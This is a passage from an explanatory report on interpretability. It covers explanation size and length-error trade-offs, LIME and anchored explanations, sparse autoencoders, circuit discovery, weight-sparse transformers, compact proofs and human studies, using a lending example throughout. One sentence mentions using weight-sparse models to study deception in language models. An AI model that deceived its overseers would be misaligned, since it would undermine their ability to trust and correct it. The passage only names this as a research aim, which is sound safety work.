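An explanation of a single decision can be short because it has to match the model only near that case. If the predicted risk changes by at most one percentage point for each 1,000 of income, one number, the applicant's own predicted risk, is within two points of the model's prediction for everybody whose income is within 2,000 of the applicant's. Rao concludes that the length of a local explanation grows only with log(Lr/δ), where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof supports this when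 one number is close enough for the whole neighbourhood. For wider neighbourhoods, it divides the space into smaller regions but doesn't count the bits needed to store each region's output, and the number of regions again grows exponentially with d. A lender who wants a local explanation to cover more applicants may therefore have to make it longer.

### The "regulatory impossibility" theorem

Rao uses these results to derive a theorem that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error all at once. Rao assumes that people can understand explanations only up to some number of bits. A model with unrestricted capabilities can have a Kolmogorov complexity above that limit, so any explanation people can understand must differ from the model somewhere. Rao says the error stops being negligible as the gap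 in complexity widens.

The last step doesn't follow. Rao's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible change in a single output, and it doesn't grow with K(f). For a yes/no model the limit is 1, but only because Rao uses the worst-case error, which is 1 whether the explanation is wrong about one applicant or all of them. For a risk score that can take any value, the limit is zero, since two scores can be arbitrarily close. An explanation that disagrees with the lender's model about one applicant in a million is consistent with everything Rao proves, and most regulators would probably accept it.

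Program length is also a poor measure of how much effort a person needs to understand a model. A few lines of code can scramble a number so that nobody could predict the result by reading them. A list of the 500 towns where a lender has branches takes thousands of bits, yet anyone can look up a town in it. Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the mental effort needed to understand a model, but also lists measures closer to human thinking as future work.

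For a particular model, a rule that sets both a maximum length and a maximum error may require an explanation that doesn't exist. A regulator who wants to set both limits should therefore look at the trade-off curve between length and error first.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that takes the model's performance into account. Leaving out small terms, it is

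prediction loss + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the right answers.

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. If the right answers are long and intricate, as essays and images are, a model that predicts them well can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the behaviour that matters for the application. Their theorem still allows a short explanation that is almost faithful. It hardly restricts lending models, because "repay" or "default" takes one bit to state, so the right-hand side is close to zero.

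*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which a tree of limited depth is enough. Suppose a model accepts every case inside a circle and rejects every case outside it.

- If a tree can ask only how high up a case is, it can't copy the model well, however many questions it asks.
- If it can ask which side of any straight line a case is on, it can get as close to the model as we like. But it needs more and more lines as the cases crowd towards the circle.
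- If no cases lie in a narrow band just outside the circle, a polygon fits inside the band and the tree makes no errors. Eight lines are enough when the band is a tenth of the radius wide, and 23 when it is a hundredth.

Bressan and colleagues prove that, for simple types of question, every yes/no model falls into one of these three categories. In the third, a single tree depth is enough for any level of accuracy and any distribution of cases. A model belongs to the third category if the depth needed for each level of accuracy has any guaranteed limit, however fast that limit grows. The theorem shows that a tree of sufficient depth exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it, and the tree may be too deep to read. How much a lender loses by staying small therefore depends on its model and its applicants, and the lender has to measure the loss.

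### When small models keep up

Researchers disagree about whether readable models have to be less accurate. A slide from DARPA, the US military's research agency, suggests an inherent trade-off between performance and explainability, and several papers on healthcare assume one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has disputed this, citing readable models that match the best unreadable ones and cases where choosing a readable model improved performance. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) explains how both sides can be right.

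A readability requirement can be treated as a restriction on which models a training program may choose. The chosen model's error on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set. Estimation error is the error added by choosing from limited data, which may favour a model that fits the sample by luck. Restricting the set to small models can't lower the approximation error, because the larger set already contained them. It can lower the estimation error, because fewer models might fit the sample by luck.

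Here is an invented example, which assumes that estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants.

| Permitted models | Approximation error | Total error with 2,000 applicants | Total error with 200,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trees | 19% | 19 + 1 = 20% | 19 + 0.1 = 19.1% |
| Trees of any size | 18% | 18 + 4 = 22% | 18 + 0.4 = 18.4% |

Limiting a model's size improves accuracy for a lender with few records but reduces it for one with many. The improvement comes from having fewer models to choose from, not from readability. Unreadable models can reduce estimation error in other ways, as a random forest does by averaging many trees, so a small tree that beats a large, overfitted one may still be less accurate than a good forest.

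Dziugaite and colleagues note that the restriction can also make training harder. For some problems, a computer can quickly find a large formula that fits the data, while finding a simple one would take too long.

They single out work by Lesia Semenova and Rudin as the most relevant to the dispute because it offers a way to tell whether a problem has a simple, accurate model. The work concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is close to the lowest. If many different models are almost equally good, one of them is more likely to be small. A large set doesn't guarantee a small model, but a lender can check for one by listing the small trees in the set, as PRAXIS does.

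Noise enlarges the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose that, if nothing unexpected happened, a complex model would be wrong about 6 per cent of borrowers and a small tree about 10 per cent. If illness, redundancy and good luck then reverse the outcome for a random 20 per cent of borrowers, the error rates become 23.6 and 26 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. Noise also tends to increase estimation error, especially for flexible models. This may be why small models often do well on records about people, whose futures depend on many things that aren't recorded. For example, the three-rule list for Broward County was about as accurate as COMPAS.

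Small models are more likely to lose accuracy when the outcome is an exact but complicated function of the inputs. On the chess data set Chessbig, for example, C5.0's huge tree was far more accurate than Classy's list. But noise-free data doesn't always need a large model, since a small tree solved Bohanec and Bratko's chess problem perfectly. Small models also do well mainly on tables of meaningful attributes, rather than on photographs.

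### Measured prices

*The Price of Interpretability* defines the price as the accuracy lost by choosing the best model at a given level of interpretability. It also argues that size alone is too crude a measure of interpretability, because people read a model one step at a time. For example, two trees for identifying irises have the same depth, number of splits and number of errors, but the first question in one already sorts most of the flowers correctly, while the first question in the other is of little use until the reader reaches the next questions.

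The paper's other example predicts a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled to comparable units:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight.

The formula's average squared error is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a formula with no attributes. A reader can add the height and weight terms in either order and reach the same formula, but the error after one step depends on which comes first. It is 1.13 if they start with height and 4.74 if they start with weight, because the weight term by itself implies that heavier children are younger.

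The best formula using height alone multiplies it by about 1.27 and has an error of about 0.42, so allowing only one attribute raises the error by 0.17 here. That formula is also the most accurate first step, but a reader who starts there has to add weight and then change the height coefficient, which makes three steps. A model that makes sense at every stage may therefore need a longer explanation.

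In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measures in dollars the loss from keeping a policy readable. Before December 2003, a retailer of durable goods mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Zhang used about 150 facts about the households' past purchases to build policies for choosing who should get a coupon, and tested the policies on a fifth of the households. The readable policy had to fit in one sentence. The version with three conditions selected customers who spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring, or who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

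| Policy | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained to choose the most profitable policy | $3.03 |
| Sentence with three conditions | $2.80 |
| Causal forest, which estimates each customer's response | $2.78 |
| Lasso, a weighted sum with few attributes | $2.70 |
| Coupons for everyone | $2.42 |

The sentence earns 23 cents less per customer than the neural network, a loss of 7.5 per cent. But it earns about as much as the causal forest, a standard method, so a firm that already uses one would lose little or nothing by switching. The 7.5 per cent may also overstate the loss. Zhang chose the neural network as the benchmark because it did best of four methods in the test, and the top score in such a comparison is often partly due to luck. Only 3.6 per cent of customers bought anything that December, so the test depends on fewer than 1,300 buyers.

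Zhang also shows that a firm earns more by fitting the sentence directly to the sales data than by making it imitate the neural network, because imitation copies the network's mistakes. Likewise, a lender that wants to replace its model with a small tree should train the tree on repayment records. It needs a surrogate only to explain a model it will keep using.

A firm's lost profit isn't always a loss to society. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang says that a firm with few competitors can use an unreadable model to extract more money from its customers, so a simpler policy may leave some of that money with them. Where firms compete, a more accurate model can lead to better offers. Zhang also warns that a simple rule can discriminate more than a complex model.

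In the lending example, the loss from keeping the tree small depends on how the lender measures it. Suppose each repaid loan earns 100 and each default loses 400. Lending to all 1,000 applicants in the leaf earns 50,000. Split A lets the lender refuse the group of 40, which avoids 6,400 in losses, gives up 2,400 in earnings and raises the total to 54,000. A cap that leaves no room for A therefore costs 4,000, or 7.4 per cent of the possible profit. Leaving out split B costs 1,000. If the tree could only predict the more likely outcome, as in the earlier error counts, both splits would appear worthless.

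### Explanations that miss their own case

For explanations of a single prediction, LIME looks for the explanation g with the lowest value of

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L is the squared difference between the outputs of the complex model f and the simpler model g, weighted by closeness to the case being explained (π), and Ω is the penalty on g's complexity. The formula favours a good fit across the neighbourhood but does not require g to match f on the case itself.

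Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) explain a model's output for a case with a weighted sum that has at most k non-zero weights. They require the sum to equal the output, a condition they call anchoring. In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8 per cent. In the explanation, a low debt ratio subtracts 3 points and a short credit history adds 11, for a total of 8.

An explanation of a model's decision about an applicant can be judged by two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's over the neighbourhood, a set of variations on the applicant. Relevance error covers only the variations that get the same total from the explanation as the applicant does, and measures how much the model's outputs for them differ from its output for the applicant. For yes/no decisions, it is the share of these variations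 that get a different decision. If an explanation attributes an approval to a high income and a low debt ratio, and the model refuses 2 per cent of the applicants with both, the relevance error is 0.02.

Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 data sets and explained ten predictions from each, with k set to 5. In all 160 cases, the output of LIME's explanation differed from the model's. In seven of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than 1 on a scale where the two classes are −1 and +1, which normally means it pointed to the wrong class.

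LIME often had the lower fidelity error because it didn't have to satisfy the anchoring condition. But its relevance error was higher than that of the exact anchored method on 15 of the 16 data sets, and equal on the other. On the Nomao data set, LIME had a fidelity error of 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the anchored method. But the model made a different decision for 41 per cent of the cases that LIME's explanations treated as equivalent, compared with 23 per cent for the anchored explanations. Choosing by fidelity alone would therefore favour the explanation that describes the applicant's situation less well.

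Koriche and colleagues then varied k from 1 to 8 on four of the data sets. The relevance error of the anchored explanations fell steadily as k rose. LIME's error was higher at every size, and on the COMPAS data it didn't fall steadily. With eight weights, it was roughly four times that of the exact anchored method. They conclude that a larger budget "does not repair an unanchored explanation and may worsen it". Giving LIME more variations to learn from didn't solve the problem either.

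A larger k can do harm because each extra weight usually narrows the group of lookalikes. LIME chooses its weights to fit the whole neighbourhood, so the model may treat that narrower group quite differently from the applicant. Anchoring doesn't remove this risk completely. Koriche and colleagues prove an upper limit on the ratio of an anchored explanation's relevance error to its fidelity error. At the setting they used most, that limit rises from 4.8 with five weights to about 12 with eight. In the tests with five weights, the actual ratio never exceeded 2.

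LIME wasn't designed to minimise relevance error, and each average covers only ten predictions, which vary widely. The COMPAS result is therefore less convincing than the consistent pattern across the 16 data sets. For a lender, the practical lesson is to check that an explanation reproduces the applicant's own result before adding more reasons to it.

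## How is the size of an explanation of a neural network chosen?

LIME explains a neural network by changing its inputs and recording its outputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the network's internal parts do. Most of this research looks for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept, and circuits, which are subsets of the network's components that together produce one behaviour. A researcher has to limit how many features or components an explanation may contain, either by setting a maximum or by penalising each one added, as with a decision tree.

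### Features and their two size settings

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 768 of them at each layer. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network stores far more concepts than there are numbers in the list. The usual hypothesis is that each concept has its own pattern across all 768 numbers, and that a token's activations are the sum of a few of these patterns. For the token "Canada", they might be the patterns for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

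A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network meant to recover the patterns in another network's activations. It learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each token's activations by adding up a few of those features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

The explanation has two sizes: D, the number of features in the dictionary, and L0, the average number of features active on a token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that D is a choice and differs from the unknown number of concepts in the network. L0 determines how many labels a reader needs in order to understand one token.

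A researcher can cap L0 directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives 32 to 150 as the common range for k. BatchTopK caps the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

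The alternative to a cap is to add a penalty for active features to the reconstruction error. The original version penalised how strongly features were active, so it also made the remaining features weaker than they should have been. Some later versions penalise the number of active features (L0) instead. Either way, it is hard to predict what L0 a given penalty weight will produce. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore adjusts the weight throughout training until L0 reaches a target, which in effect turns the penalty into a cap.

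*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses both a cap and a penalty, adding the penalty to a TopK autoencoder. It chooses the penalty value that makes features respond most consistently to a single concept, provided that the reconstruction is no worse than with the cap alone. Goldstein and Buja chose their penalty for house-price trees in a similar way, but accepted a 10 per cent increase in error.

### Choosing features by description length

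A larger dictionary usually lets each token use fewer features, so the two sizes have to be weighed against each other. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to do this with minimum description length. The sender transmits each token's activations by naming the active features and stating how strong each one is. This takes at most about

L0 × (B + lg D) bits,

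where B is the number of bits for one strength and lg D the number for naming one feature. Naming one of the lender's 30 attributes took 4.9 bits, and naming one of 25,000 features takes 14.6.

They compare a published autoencoder for GPT-2 with two extremes, setting B to 7.

| What the sender transmits | L0 | D | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
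| Features from the autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying B by lg D instead of adding them. When they are added, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Omitting them is reasonable for 25,000 features shared among a billion tokens, but not for a dictionary with an entry for every possible text, which would be impossibly long. The autoencoder, however, has an advantage because its reconstruction is only approximate, capturing 93 per cent of the variation in the activations.

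Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries with a high L0 (many active features per image) produced dots and fragments, while large ones with a low L0 produced features that looked like whole digits from the data set. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

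Description length can also show when a dictionary divides concepts too finely. Suppose concepts A and B each apply to 10 per cent of tokens. The dictionary could have two features, A and B, or three, for "only A", "only B" and "both". Three features always give a lower L0, because a token with both concepts activates one feature instead of two. Here are the lengths needed to specify which features are active.

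| Tokens with both concepts | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1 per cent of tokens, and adding the third feature makes the description slightly longer. If they nearly always occur together, adding the third feature makes the description much shorter. A researcher minimising L0 would add it in both cases.

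Some concepts may need several numbers to describe them. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups the features of an image model into blocks that switch on together, so a description can list one block instead of several features. Descriptions were shortest with two to four features per block.

Description length doesn't determine how exact the reconstruction should be. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only autoencoders whose error is within a chosen tolerance, so changing the tolerance may change the resulting L0 and D. It's also hard to train many autoencoders to nearly the same error.

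### What happens when L0 is too low

A tree that is too small leaves things out, but what remains can still be right. Without split A, for example, the lender's leaf has a default rate of 10 per cent, which is correct for the leaf as a whole. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an autoencoder with too low an L0 also gets the remaining features wrong.

One test used artificial activations built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder recovered all 50. With L0 set to 5, every feature in its dictionary was a mixture of the known features. At that setting, the mixed dictionary had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct one (4.88).

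The mixed dictionary does better because five correct features can't represent the other six that are active. If feature A usually occurs with feature B, a feature made of A plus a little of B recovers part of B without activating another feature. If A and B seldom occur together, the autoencoder subtracts a little of B. A feature for French poetry might then contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

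Researchers often compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of features active per input. Below the true L0, a dictionary that mixes features together would score better on this comparison than a perfect one. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but many features are still learned correctly. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it during training still recovered the correct features, whereas starting too low and raising it didn't.

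Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the features in a dictionary overlap, since features that mix several concepts tend to have some of them in common. In two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders near that point were also best at detecting labelled concepts. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are set too low. The overlap measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, because overlap sometimes barely changes above 200. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, so a single L0 may not suit every feature in a dictionary.

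A reader who wants only ten labels per token should probably train the autoencoder at the L0 that gives clean features, then display only the ten most active ones. Capping the autoencoder itself at ten active features seems riskier, because a limit chosen for readability could make the learned features worse.

Even a well-chosen L0 doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also found that autoencoder features were no better than raw activations for locating a concept. They copied part of a network's internal state from its run on one question into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For Gemma-2 on easy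 science questions, copying selected activations gave the predicted answer 82 per cent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 70 per cent for selected autoencoder features.

### Circuits at every size

To find a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph in which the nodes are the network's components and the edges carry information between them. In a popular test task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers score each edge by how much the answer would change if the edge carried its value from a different sentence. They keep the edges that score above a pruning threshold, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

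To check the circuit, they replace everything outside it with values from the other sentence and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. Faithfulness, a form of fidelity, is

(preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) ÷ (preference with the full model − preference with nothing).

If the full model scores "Mary" 3 units above the wrong name, the circuit scores it 2.4 above, and a model with every edge replaced scores it 3 below, faithfulness is (2.4 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.9.

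A single threshold makes methods hard to compare, because one may find better small circuits and another better large ones. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and calculate two areas. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it is zero if circuits of every size behave exactly like the full model. A method can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because some components work against the right answer and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. On the "Mary" task, one method scored a performance ratio of 3.20 on Gemma-2, so its circuits were poor explanations of the model even though they preferred the right answer about three times as strongly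 as it did.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. The table gives the circuit-model distance for random circuits, a strong baseline that estimates every edge's effect without testing each edge separately, and the best entry.

| Task and model | Random | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
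| "Mary" task, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Mary" task, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | none |

The best entries averaged several methods' scores or removed edges whose effect changed direction between samples of the data.

These tiny distances are weak evidence about circuits small enough to read, because the area weights every percentage point of size equally. Half the weight therefore goes to circuits with more than 50 per cent of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with 2 per cent of the edges or fewer, and everything with 5 per cent or more. Its distance would be about 0.03, the same as the baseline's on GPT-2. Faithfulness at each small size is more useful than the area for judging readable explanations.

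A circuit may also fail on a slightly different version of its task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines circuits containing 5 per cent of the edges. One GPT-2 circuit, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on a "letter" version of the task scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, much better than the circuit found on those sentences, so the search method, one of the simpler ones, seems unreliable at this size. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes in how faithfulness is measured often altered the scores significantly.

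### Training a network to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to contain small circuits, rather than looking for such circuits in an ordinary network. They trained small language models on Python code and set most of the weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each component therefore had few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many components.

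One study measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, it looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. This method fixes the allowed error and minimises the size, whereas the usual approach is to cap the size. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

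The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One component detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later component finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Keeping the circuits and freezing everything else at its average value preserved performance on the tasks, and removing the circuits severely reduced it.

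A circuit for closing brackets provides a harder test, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake. The model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Very long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Successful predictions like this are stronger evidence of understanding than a low edge count, which Gao and colleagues describe as only a proxy for interpretability.

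Setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both circuit size and prediction. However, the larger model takes more bits to describe, because each non-zero weight could be in more places. Ten times as many possible places adds about 3.3 bits per non-zero weight.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues hadn't scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best ones. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two, to study a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. In early tests, they used this approach to change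 an ordinary model's choice of quotation mark as intended.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for a meaning in each weight. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had one, a much larger share than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

### How much of a whole network can features replace?

A circuit explains one narrow task. To test an explanation of a whole network, researchers can replace parts of the network with the explanation and check whether the network still behaves the same way. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. A transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, uses features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

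Barez and colleagues describe a test in which transcoders replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model. The model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. This is far better than chance, since there are thousands of possible tokens, but the features miss something important on the other half. The test left the attention layers in place, so the transcoders had to account for only part of the network. Researchers can make the replacement match the original exactly on a particular prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and adding correction terms, but those terms contain what the features fail to explain.

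Results also vary by layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which use one set of features for many layers, in a small model that writes children's stories. It scores each reconstructed layer on a scale where 1 means the layer works as well as the original and 0 means it works no better than a blank one. The average score was more than 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

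*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. It splits each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, and trains the pieces so that as few as possible are needed for any input. During training, an adversary removes whichever combination of supposedly unneeded pieces would do the most damage, so a piece can't seem unnecessary just because another one cancels its effect. On a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the method gave a better trade-off between the number of active parts and reconstruction than transcoders did, with less splitting of concepts.

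Bushnaq and colleagues agree that explanations should be short, but they want a short description of how the weights produce the activations, whereas an autoencoder gives a short description of what the activations contain. Describing the weights should make it easier to edit the network or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar text. In one test, they used pieces of their description to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions.

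### Judging an explanation by the proof it permits

All these tests use a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for a network over every possible input. An explanation is good if the proof is short and the accuracy it guarantees is close to the network's actual accuracy.

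A lender could calculate what share of the billion combinations of its 30 attributes its model refuses by running the model on all of them. If the lender knew that the model was equivalent to a decision tree with five leaves, it could instead add up the shares covered by the leaves that refuse, which takes at most five steps. Because the tree explains what the model does, it allows a shorter proof of the share refused.

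Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so all of them can be checked. By studying the weights, they found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy the number that gets the most. They turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths, measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed.

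| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers, ignoring order | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also treat groups of small numbers as one worst case | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without using which parts vary most | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof works because any network of this kind that gives the right answer on certain simpler inputs must also give the right answer on mixtures of them. It needs about four million times fewer operations than checking everything and loses less than five percentage points. The third proof is only 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. As with the chess tree, most of the explanation's length can be cut with little loss, but further cuts lose much more.

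The proofs in the last two rows have the same length but very different guarantees. The one with the better guarantee uses an extra fact about the network, namely which of two terms varies most with a particular number. A proof's length therefore isn't enough to judge an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess both accuracy and simplicity, and says the method can be applied to explanations from any other mechanistic technique. When Gross and colleagues compared networks using proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose real weights were closer to the simplified description of attention, although the relationship was loose.

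Compact proofs are much stricter than tests on a sample. The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. The resulting errors can build up from layer to layer. If each layer could at most double an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to 0.16 after four layers, and a proof would have to allow for that even if the errors nearly always cancelled out. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in networks with a single layer, where simplifying several tables of weights separately made the guarantee worthless.

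They also had to write each type of proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to construct a proof from any crosscoder. The errors are still too large to guarantee anything about a full language model, but the method gives a useful guarantee within a single MLP layer. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers added a penalty for this overlap during training. When they then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the middle layer retained 63 per cent of the performance that all the features together had recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. A much larger penalty made the explanation even simpler, but halved the performance that the full set of features could recover.

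## How much complexity can people use?

A lender that caps its decision tree at eight leaves to help readers assumes they would do worse with a larger one. To test this, researchers have to give people models of different sizes and record how long they take, how often they are right and which mistakes they notice.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, compared several kinds of complexity in decision sets, which are collections of independent rules that a person can scan for the one that applies. The rules described the food that imaginary aliens liked, or the medicines that suited them, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge. In an example from the longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), an alien that is calm,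 or nodding in sunny weather, wants either spices or vegetables with grains.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time:

- **Length.** The set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's conclusion had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New concepts.** The set used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts. It either gave each concept a name and defined it on a separate line, or spelled it out wherever a rule needed it.
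- **Repetition.** The facts about the alien appeared in the rules 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

A lender would introduce a new concept if it defined a "stretched" applicant as someone whose loan exceeds half a year's income and who has been in their job for less than a year, and then used "stretched" in other rules.

Participants did three tasks with each set. In simulation, they worked out a recommendation from the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation was right.

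Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and excluded those who failed the practice questions, which left 367. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table gives their estimates of how many seconds each change added to a correct answer.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
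| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Repetition had no significant effect in either setting. Length had a significant effect in only one, which was recipes according to the paper's text but medicines according to the p-values in its table.

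A budget that counts only lines would therefore miss the most time-consuming kind of complexity. The gap may be smaller in practice, though, because participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. A concept that matters only to other applicants would probably take a reader less time.

People were faster when the rules spelled the concepts out, although the researchers had expected names to help. Names may have slowed people down because they had to look at two lines instead of one. The concepts were also unfamiliar, and each name appeared only twice. Loan officers might save time with a term they use every day.

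None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, but the type of question did. In the length experiments, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question when the subject was medicines, and under a fifth when it was recipes. If 90 per cent of people got a simulation question right, about 69 per cent would get the counterfactual one right for medicines and about 62 per cent for recipes. Going from one new concept to five would lower accuracy only from 90 per cent to about 89. The difference between question types matters for lending because a refused applicant's question is often counterfactual, such as whether another year in the same job would have changed the decision.

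People under time pressure might make more mistakes with a complex model instead of taking longer over it. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that time limits greatly reduced accuracy, because people guessed rather than risk giving no answer. The practice questions had also screened out the people most likely to struggle.

The same group's earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), recruited 600 people for the verification task alone. An extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later study. A new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds, and a repetition added just over two seconds. The order of these three effects is the same in both studies, so it is more reliable than any exact ratio between the effects of lines and concepts. In the tasks about medicines, accuracy fell slightly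 as the rules got longer but rose with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more carefully.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

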